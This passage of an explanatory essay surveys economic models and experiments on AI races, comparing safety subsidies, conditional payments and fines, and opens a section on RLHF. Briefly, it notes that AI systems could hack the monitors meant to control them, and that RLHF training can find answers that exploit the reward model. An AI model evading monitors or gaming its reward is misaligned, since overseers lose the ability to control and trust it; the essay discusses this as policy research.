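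A commenter on the post points out another weakness in his model. Monitors and other controls can have security flaws, and AI systems are getting better at hacking. If the company in the example keeps the same monitor while its AI systems improve, the monitor may cut risk by less than 40 percent, even though the company still gives up the full 4 percent for it.

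## What happens when developers race each other?

Racing developers tend to use part of any safety gain to build stronger systems, or to build them sooner, because a developer that doesn't may lose to one that does. In most formal models the world still ends up safer, but less so than if developers hadn't reacted to the gain. The effect of unrestricted funding is harder to predict. It depends on how many developers are racing and how much harder it is to make stronger systems safe.

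### When rivals spend the gain

Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, introduces the safety-performance tradeoff with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, and every company learns how to use it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets a company build a stronger system at the old level of risk, and competing companies may all do that.

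For example, suppose two firms each choose a performance level of 1, 2 or 3, where 3 is the highest anyone can build. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster, and both firms lose 1 if either causes a disaster. The table gives made-up figures for the chance that a firm causes no disaster.

| Performance | Before any breakthrough | After one breakthrough | After two |
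|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 (the limit) | 80% | 90% | 95% |

At first both firms choose 2. Either could move to 3 and win 60 percent of the time instead of 50, but the extra danger would lower its expected payoff from 0.215 to 0.152. After the first breakthrough, moving to 3 raises a firm's payoff from 0.354 to 0.368. Its rival has the same incentive, so both move. Each firm then has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster and an expected payoff of 0.215, the same as before the breakthrough.

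After the second breakthrough, the firms stay at level 3 because there is none higher, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 81 to 90 percent.

Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in its app. Safety insights may not raise total safety until alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the limit of performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already building the strongest systems they can. As with a single developer, a company that is holding back can offset more of the safety gain by building stronger systems.

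The limit may move, though. If safety research also helps people invent stronger systems, some of the gain is lost even for companies that were at the limit. However, Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to increase total risk. In the model, that can happen only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest between firms has a particular mathematical form.

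### Cheaper compute in a contest

Jensen and colleagues, who include Trager, put these ideas into a model where firms pay for their compute. Performance and safety follow the two formulas for a single developer: performance grows with the power β of performance compute, and the odds of safety grow with the power α of safety compute but shrink with the power θ of performance. The race adds a contest:

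chance of winning = own performance ÷ everyone's performance

In the main version, each firm can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. A firm chooses its safety and performance compute to maximise

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − compute bill

where the prize is worth 1. The firms have no fixed budget, so they buy as much compute as the prize justifies.

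Cheaper compute makes identical firms less safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β. This is because, as with a single developer, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when θβ is greater than α.

When α and β are both 0.5, the cut-off for θ is 1. Doubling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5.

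Racing firms also increase both inputs when the price halves, though they don't exactly double them. The next table shows what two identical firms do if each starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster and a disaster costs each firm half as much as winning is worth. It also includes two policies that Jensen and colleagues don't study, each of which changes the price of only one kind of compute.

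| θ | Policy for both firms | Safety compute | Performance compute | Each firm's chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half-price compute for any use | +84% | +110% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | Half-price safety compute | +68% | +9% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | Double-price performance compute | −8% | −48% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | Half-price compute for any use | +109% | +79% | 89.4% |
| 1.5 | Half-price safety compute | +80% | +22% | 91.2% |
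| 1.5 | Double-price performance compute | −15% | −34% | 91.8% |

The subsidy for safety compute raises performance in both cases, even though the firms can't spend it on performance. This happens because when a disaster is less likely, winning is worth more and extra performance puts less at risk. At a θ of 1.5, the increase in performance cancels about half of the possible gain in safety. If the firms had bought the same extra safety compute but kept performance the same, each would have had a 92.4 percent chance of causing no disaster, instead of 91.2 percent.

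The higher price for performance compute has the opposite side effect. The firms buy less safety compute because weaker systems are already safer, but the fall in performance more than makes up for the reduced spending on safety.

Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues note that some safety benchmarks improve with compute in a regular way, and that in one study helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size. Those results concern the behaviour of chatbots from 2021 and 2022, so they don't measure how much harder it is to keep control of a system that can do a researcher's job.

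### Subsidising one racer

A subsidy for one firm also changes what its rival does. In the example with θ at 1.5, suppose only one firm gets half-price compute for any use. Its rival, now more likely to lose, cuts safety compute by 4 percent and buys 1 percent more performance compute. The chance that neither firm causes a disaster falls from 81 to 80.7 percent. With θ at 0.5, the rival cuts safety compute by 5 percent, but the subsidised firm's improvement in safety more than offsets this, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 82 percent.

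Jensen and colleagues find that as a subsidy makes one firm's compute almost free, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent, even if a smaller subsidy would have made disaster more likely. The favoured firm is so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, and it can put its cheap compute into safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. If the firm also values stronger AI for its own sake, it may keep improving performance after its rivals have dropped out.

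The best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ, which measures how much harder stronger systems are to make safe. When θ is high, it is better to subsidise the firm that is already better at producing performance, because this takes some competitive pressure off it. Subsidising the weaker firm narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners. When θ is low and each firm can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker firm, because widening the gap mainly pushes that firm to cut corners. At the highest values of θ in one of the paper's examples, subsidising neither firm was safest.

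Subsidising the more careful firm isn't reliably better either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, then subsidising the worried firm is better than subsidising the rival. If the two firms' beliefs are closer together, it can be worse. Jensen and colleagues also consider firms that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Under many of the values they tried, it was better to subsidise the less careful firm. That firm reacts more strongly to competition, so it eases off more when given an advantage, while the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

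Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically instead of proving them, because the model is hard to solve with algebra. They had a computer find the firms' best strategies at many parameter values, and each claim held at all of them. A claim could still fail at values they didn't test. The findings about extreme subsidies and extreme differences between firms are also weak evidence about ordinary ones, as the researchers warn.

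### More money for every racer

If developers can offset an earmarked grant by cutting their own spending on the same work, the grant gives them more resources for everything. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model, more resources always speed up AGI. Whether they raise or lower conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

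Each firm expects to gain from AGI below that number and to lose above it, yet firms race even when they expect to lose. Dziuda, one of the co-authors, explains why in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method and finds a similar "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money.

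Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Since the effect changes sign, they must increase conditional risk when there are many.

A much simpler race shows one way this reversal can happen, though the paper's own model may work differently. Suppose n firms each have R units of resources and spend a share x of them on speed. AGI arrives at a yearly rate equal to the firms' total speed, n × x × R. The chance of catastrophe equals the x of the firm that gets there first. That firm gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 1 if there is. Firms discount the future at a rate of 1 a year, which makes them very impatient but keeps the numbers simple. Each firm chooses its best x given the others' choices.

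| Firms | A firm's average payoff when AGI arrives | Risk with 1 unit of resources each | Risk with 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | Zero | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | Negative | 26.7% | 28.2% |

With two firms, each expects AGI to be good for it on average, which gives it a reason to choose speed over safety. When its rival has ten times the resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so hurrying matters less and each firm moves towards safety. With five firms, each would rather AGI came later, so it limits its spending on speed. When the other four have ten times the resources, AGI will come soon whatever one firm does, so slowing down achieves less and each firm moves towards speed.

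The changes in risk here are small for a tenfold increase in resources, but AGI arrives far sooner in every row. With two firms, the expected wait falls from about two years to under three months. That could matter more than the change in conditional risk if governments and outside researchers need time to prepare.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so total speed and conditional risk both rise. A safety fund could therefore do harm by keeping an extra firm in the race, even if the same money would have reduced risk had it gone to the firms already there. Dziuda favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

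### When faster safety progress leads to restraint

In the models so far, firms make one choice and stick to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the stronger firm's capability is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good.

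Money for outside safety research would raise g. The firms might then race or pace themselves, which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. As in the paper's examples, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a rate of 1.

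| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is possible if risk is at least | Racing is possible if risk is at most | Outcome if risk is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours restraint because a firm that paces itself gives up less growth. When g is 0.25, a racing firm advances four times as fast as the threshold. When g is 0.9, it advances only 11 percent faster, and the extra growth isn't worth a constant risk of losing everything.

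Capability still rises. Firms that pace themselves advance at speed g, so raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes their capability grow 80 percent faster, almost as fast as in a race. This growth is in safe capability because it stays within the safety threshold. Firms that keep racing already move at full speed, so faster safety progress can't speed them up. It only makes the gap between their capability and the threshold grow more slowly.

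In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. Safety funding that moves firms into this middle range may therefore change nothing unless their expectations also change.

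Safety progress doesn't always end the race, either. Suppose risk is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. If safety progress is almost as fast as the race, the firms move above the threshold so slowly that racing stays fairly safe for a long time. With the paper's example profits and a discount rate of 3, racing remains possible at every safety speed below 1, provided risk rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance. If risk rises by less than 2, the firms can't sustain pacing at all.

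Secrecy makes restraint harder. The paper also considers firms that see each other's models only after a delay, when the models are deployed, so a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle row of the table, pacing breaks down if the delay is longer than about 0.09 units of time. In that time, a racing firm would gain enough capability to raise its own profit by 19 percent. A public safety programme could therefore do more good if combined with some way of seeing what laboratories have built but not released.

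The firms in this model can't buy safety themselves, so the model fits a grant to a university better than a grant to a developer. It also can't be used to tell whether publicly funded safety work would replace the firms' own.

### How large are the effects?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories, each with the same 50-5-45 split of compute as in Gan's companion paper on safety research. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research. One laboratory wins a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

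| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, laboratories would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the industry's cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.0025. Racing laboratories accept it only if it lowers that hazard by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. A small part of the difference arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the industry. Most of it arises because a laboratory that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

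In the model, the race also cancels part of the gain from safety work. Suppose every laboratory has to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent under Gan's formulas. But they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance is 53.6 percent. The takeoff lasts about 16 months instead of 18. So the safety work brings dangerous capability forward by two months but still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 if capability research had stayed at 50 percent.

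More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yields 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent as long as the laboratories keep their old speed. But they respond by raising capability research to 61 percent of compute, which by the same formulas brings the risk back up to about 66 percent.

Real laboratories would probably react less than this. In the first example, safety takes 25 percent of compute and capability research takes 75 percent, which leaves none for customers. Gan's model allows this because the laboratories in it don't try to maximise customer revenue, but a company with Anthropic's compute bills can't give up that revenue.

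The levels of risk also deserve little weight. The 75 percent chance and the 18-month takeoff come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then chose a value for the importance of arriving early to make the model produce that figure. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value would produce it. The share of the safety gain that racing wastes is more informative than the level of risk, but it depends on the same inputs.

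A single laboratory's restraint has an uncertain effect on the others. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to being more careful. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than three times the value that every surviving laboratory keeps. If it is worth less, they speed up. In the main example it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals. They do respond to a large one, but they slow only part of the way. A grant that persuades one developer to be careful therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

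### Why the models disagree

The models give different answers mostly because they hold different things fixed.

| Model | What firms choose | What is fixed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling Cooperation | Performance | The limit on performance | Better safety methods raise performance until firms reach the limit |
| Jensen and colleagues | Safety and performance compute | The prize and the number of firms | Cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is above α/β |
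| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The split between speed and safety | Each firm's total resources | More resources bring AGI forward, and raise conditional risk if there are many firms |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment | The speed of safety progress | Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely |
| Gan | Compute for capability research | Compute for safety | Better safety leads laboratories to speed up, which wastes part of the gain |

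The last two rows conflict most sharply, because safety progress slows the race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but speeds up the race in Gan's model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing firms are already at top speed, so they can only slow down. Gan's three laboratories use half of their compute for capability research, so they have room to go faster. With four laboratories, Gan's model has them using the maximum of 95 percent, so they couldn't waste a safety gain by speeding up either. The limit on performance in Trager's model has the same effect.

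The two models also differ in whether firms can respond to each other. Gan's laboratories each choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can, which is how they sustain restraint when racing is also possible. Real companies can watch each other's releases and react within months, but they see much less of what their rivals are training.

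Jensen and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study changes in resources, not in safety methods. Their results apply to cheap compute and to grants that developers can spend freely, and they don't show that safety research backfires. In the worked example with θ at 1.5, half-price compute for any use made both firms more dangerous. Half-price safety compute made them safer even though it also raised their capability, as it did for a single developer.

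## Which subsidies and penalties work best in models and experiments?

In models that compare policies directly, paying companies for meeting a safety standard or fining them for missing it tends to work better than discounting safety work. Fines cost the public far less than payments, but they can stop useful development where the danger is small. A weak standard aimed at the wrong company can make AI less safe. The experimental evidence is thin. In the main race experiment with people, participants took somewhat fewer risks when the maximum chance of losing their winnings was 60 percent instead of 10 percent, but no fewer when it was 90 percent.

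### Paying for results

Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu compare three policies in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which builds on their earlier race model. The first gives developers cheaper inputs for safety research only. Under the second, an outside body audits each developer's spending plan and subsidises all of the developer's spending if the plan meets a safety threshold. Under the third, developers whose plans fail the audit pay a penalty. All three promote safety better than computing subsidies that developers can use as they like. The second and third can be significantly better than the first in both cost and safety.

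The formulas in the earlier model by Jensen and colleagues show why. In this example, θ is 1.5 and the two identical racing firms each start with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. For simplicity, a certified firm here gets a fixed payment instead of a discount on all its spending. The last two columns are percentages of the prize for winning.

| Policy for both firms | Safety compute | Performance compute | Each firm's chance of causing no disaster | Public cost per firm | Each firm's average payoff |
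|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 0 | 22.9 |
| Half-price safety compute | +80% | +22% | 91.2% | 3.6 | 24.7 |
| Payment for reaching 91.2% | +12% | −11% | 91.2% | 0.14 | 25.2 |
| Payment for reaching 95% | +53% | −51% | 95% | 3.1 | 35.2 |
| Fine for missing 95% | +53% | −51% | 95% | 0 | 32.1 |

The discount and the first payment make the firms equally safe, but the discount costs about 25 times as much. It covers half the price of all safety compute, including what the firms would have bought anyway, and the firms respond to the lower danger by building stronger systems. The payment only has to cover the profit a firm loses by meeting the safety standard. That loss is tiny for a small improvement, because small changes to a firm's most profitable plan barely reduce its profit. The firm can also meet the standard partly by holding back performance, which the discount doesn't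 reward.

Neither firm pays the fine, because both comply, and both are better off than they would be without it. If both meet the 95 percent standard, each has an average payoff of 32.1. A firm that breaks the standard while its rival keeps it gets 35.0, so without a penalty neither keeps it and both end up with 22.9. A fine of 3.1 removes the incentive to break it. Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu argue more generally that developers may prefer a more severe penalty if it is needed to stop their competitors from defecting.

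These results assume an auditor can distinguish a 95 percent chance of safety from a 90 percent chance, but nobody can measure the safety of frontier AI that precisely. Performance also has no value in the model beyond its role in winning the race. If customers or patients would have benefited from the stronger systems, halving performance compute causes a loss that the table leaves out.

Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu stress that a developer qualifies for certification only if it will meet the target after it receives the subsidy. Funding a developer because of its good record is different, since that developer could become less safe once it had more money, and its rivals could become reckless in response.

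A penalty on one developer may have a better effect on its rivals. The related post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* models two competing developers, one of which faces a higher cost if there is a disaster, as it would under stricter liability. That developer becomes safer, and its rival also becomes a little safer because it faces less competition. The result comes from a numerical example, so it may not hold generally.

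### What would a conditional subsidy cost?

Conditional payments look less attractive for a developer with a fixed budget. The developer in the running example has a budget of 100 and values capability at √(S × U), so it starts with 50 units of each kind, together worth 50 to it. Suppose the government pays any developer that keeps unsafe capability at or below 20 units.

A developer that accepts a payment of X can buy 20 unsafe units and 80 + X safe ones. It accepts only if this is worth at least 50:

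√((80 + X) × 20) ≥ 50

The smallest payment that satisfies this is 45. The developer then has 125 units of safe capability and 20 of unsafe capability. A fine of 20 is enough to enforce the same limit.

| Policy | Public cost | Safe capability | Unsafe capability | Developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Earmarked grant of 45 | 45 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Payment of 45 for staying within the limit | 45 | 125 | 20 | 50 |
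| Fine of 20 for exceeding the limit | 0 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Fine of 10 plus payment of 21.25 | 21.25 | 101.25 | 20 | 45 |

The conditional payment is a far better use of 45 than the grant. It produces 45 more units of safe capability than the fine, so it may be worth its cost if safe systems protect people from unsafe ones. If the aim is only to limit unsafe capability, the fine works equally well and costs only the inspections, which the payment also requires.

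For a firm that can raise money freely, the payment needed to enforce a limit is the same size as the fine. In the earlier example with b = 1, a payment of 3 would enforce the 6-unit limit as well as the fine of 3. The fixed-budget developer needs a payment more than twice the size of the fine because it can spend the money only on more safe capability, and each extra safe unit is worth less when the developer has only 20 unsafe units to combine with it.

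The gap between the payment and the fine depends heavily on how readily the developer can switch between safe and unsafe capability. At an elasticity of 2, the developer needs a payment of 13.5 or a fine of 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fine of 36 works, but no payment is large enough, because with only 20 unsafe units, even unlimited safe capability would be worth less to the developer than its original mix. A real company could give the extra money to its shareholders, so some payment would probably be large enough. But a laboratory that depends on unrestricted models for its research could turn down a very large offer.

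Imperfect audits are also a bigger problem for payments than for fines. Suppose a developer can submit a false spending plan and, if it fools the auditor, spend the payment as it likes. At an elasticity of 1, a one-in-ten chance of fooling the auditor raises the payment needed to keep the developer honest from 45 to about 61. A one-in-four chance raises it to 240. Above that, no payment works, because a larger payment also increases the reward for cheating. With the same one-in-four chance of escaping detection, a fine of about 27 is enough.

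Payments do have an advantage if developers can choose whether to take part, because a payment raises the benefit of joining and a fine can't. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* models a developer that decides both whether to join a regulatory scheme and whether to follow its rules. In its example, a fine that is too low, poor detection, or too little benefit from membership becomes a problem before an excessive fine does. Combining a payment with a fine also allows each to be smaller. In the last row of the table, the fine of 10 is too small to work by itself, but it cuts the payment needed by more than half.

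### When does punishment go too far?

Companies can also reward or punish each other. They might share staff and knowledge with careful rivals, or refuse to work with careless ones and report them to the authorities. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study when these rewards and punishments make a race safer.

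In the model, two firms race for a prize. An unsafe firm moves faster than a safe one and avoids the cost of safety work, but it has a chance r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns more. Suppose unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is so large that other earnings hardly matter. The next table shows a firm's average winnings per unit of time, as a share of what a lone safe firm would win.

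| Firm | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − r) | 0.75 × (1 − r) |

Two unsafe firms do better than two safe ones if the risk, r, is below 33 percent, because 0.75 × (1 − r) is then more than 0.5. But unsafe behaviour spreads at any risk below 78 percent, because it then earns more on average against safe and unsafe rivals. Between 33 and 78 percent, the firms would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. Han and his co-authors argue that only this middle range needs intervention.

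In the model, safe firms can also punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, though this slows the safe firms too. If the punishment stops both firms, an unsafe firm gains nothing from meeting a safe one. Safe behaviour then spreads whenever the risk is above 33 percent, which is exactly the range where it helps.

Punishment that works too well leads to overregulation. If a safe firm could stop an unsafe rival with almost no loss to itself, the safe firm would win the whole prize, and safe behaviour would spread even where the risk was close to zero. At a risk of 10 percent, two safe firms win 0.5 each, about a quarter less than the 0.675 each that two unsafe firms would have won.

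Rewards don't have this problem. Suppose safe firms help each other and both get a net gain in speed. Safe behaviour spreads only if two such firms do much better than two unsafe ones, so rewards can't impose safety where the firms would be better off without it. Rewards are also weaker than penalties. If safe firms become 50 percent faster, safe behaviour spreads at risks above 67 percent instead of 78 percent. To lower that threshold to 33 percent and close the whole gap, safe firms would have to become three times as fast.

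The warning about overregulation depends on whose losses are counted. In this model, a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk, and Han and colleagues judge outcomes mainly by what the firms earn. If a disaster could also kill people outside the company, letting firms race at a 10 percent risk would look much worse, and strict punishment would look much better. Rewarding safe firms would also have a drawback, because they would reach powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

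### Standards that lower safety

For many AI products, one company creates a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the creator first raises safety to a level x and the specialist then raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. With revenue of 4 for each unit of final safety, shared equally, their profits are

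creator: 2y − x²

specialist: 2y − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety, so the product reaches 2. The next table shows what happens under different minimum standards.

| Standard for creator | Standard for specialist | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
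| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

A standard of 1.8 lowers safety even though the product was already safer than that. The creator knows the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, any standard between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A standard below 1.5 has no effect because the creator would lose too much revenue by spending nothing on safety. A standard above 2 makes the product safer, but the specialist does most of the work and keeps little or none of the profit.

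Setting standards for both companies avoids the problem. In the last row, the product is safer and both companies earn more than without regulation. Each can count on the other to do its part, which neither could credibly promise before.

This result matters most for rules on particular uses of AI. It matters less for the frontier laws in California, New York and the EU, which mostly put duties on the developers of the underlying models. However, a similar problem could arise if the law required a developer's customers to catch dangerous behaviour and the developer relied on them to do so.

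The backfiring effect may also depend on how Laufer and co-authors set up their model. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model of an AI supplier and its competing customers, where minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the supplier or its customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

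Fines and subsidies both raise safety in Tsoy's model, but a subsidy seems more useful when it goes to the supplier than to its customers. The supplier may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit, whereas competition generally pushes the customers to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

These findings have little bearing on a race to build the most powerful AI, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. Developers in that model therefore never have to choose between a safer system and a stronger one, and most results about racing depend on that choice.

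### What do people do in a race?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to take part in a simple race, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other person.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned slightly more per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

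Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. A player who always made unsafe choices faced the maximum risk, and a player who did so half the time faced half that risk. The researchers compared three levels of maximum risk.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were unsafe |
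|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Unsafe play was therefore less common at higher risk. The rates, test statistics and effect sizes all show the most unsafe play at 10 percent risk, although one chart caption in the paper states the opposite.

The effect is fairly weak evidence that people respond to risk. The difference between 10 and 60 percent is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). The researchers had planned to compare only 60 and 90 percent, where they found no difference, and they added the 10 percent group later. In that group, 69 percent of participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. In a statistical model of later rounds that accounts for nationality and other traits, the effect of maximum risk is no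 longer clear.

The rules of the game may explain part of the weak response. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also stays safe earns 59 points on average, including half the prize. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player earns an average of 109 points if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 103 if it is 60 percent, and 99 if it is 90 percent. When a narrow lead wins the whole prize, a penalty that grows in proportion to violations does little to prevent a first, small violation.

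Participants seemed to respond more to their rivals' choices. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the analysis planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how they played.

The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen safe, the one who was behind tended to be more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The general idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices fits the race model by Jensen and his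 co-authors. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains that safety can be especially low when one developer has a small lead, because the others may sacrifice safety to catch up.

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), put AI models in the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. These rates may not reflect informed choices about risk. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers told a different story around the same rules. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their findings to the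 models and prompts they tested.

Neither study can show how AI companies would respond to a subsidy or a fine. The human participants made quick decisions alone, for a few pounds, and a setback hurt nobody else. A company involves many people in its decisions, faces several rivals and regulators, and can harm the public. The human experiment also kept competition the same in every group, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices.

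Neither study tested a subsidy or a fine directly. A better test of the ranking by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu would lower the price of safety for some pairs, pay others for staying below a limit on unsafe moves, and fine a third group for exceeding it. If the fixed-budget example generalizes, the payment would have to be larger than the fine to have the same effect.

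## Does safety research itself make AI more capable?

Some safety research does make AI more capable, and training on human feedback is the clearest case. A laboratory can spend an entire safety grant on safety research and still produce a method that its product teams and rivals use to build more useful systems. Estimates of the size of this effect are mostly guesswork, because the best-known figures are correlations between test scores, which don't measure it.

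A finding raises unsafe capability only if it also improves systems that fail the safety standard. A cheaper monitor for coding agents makes monitored agents more attractive but does nothing for unmonitored ones. Training on human feedback can improve both, because it teaches a model to produce whatever the raters reward. (Greater willingness to release a system that seems safer is a separate effect.)

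### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model writing several answers to the same request. People say which answer they prefer, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. The usual formula is

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher should therefore win 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88 percent. The language model then writes many more answers, and training adjusts it to increase

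average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training discourages change. Without the second term, training tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people wouldn't like.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail once people could no longer judge the actions, and hoped to extend it with methods such as debate, where AI systems help people evaluate difficult claims. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version was impractical, because human judgements are expensive. He wanted to show that it worked so that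 people would start on the harder problems.

Because raters prefer smarter models, the same training also made models more useful for ordinary tasks.

### How much did it speed up AI?

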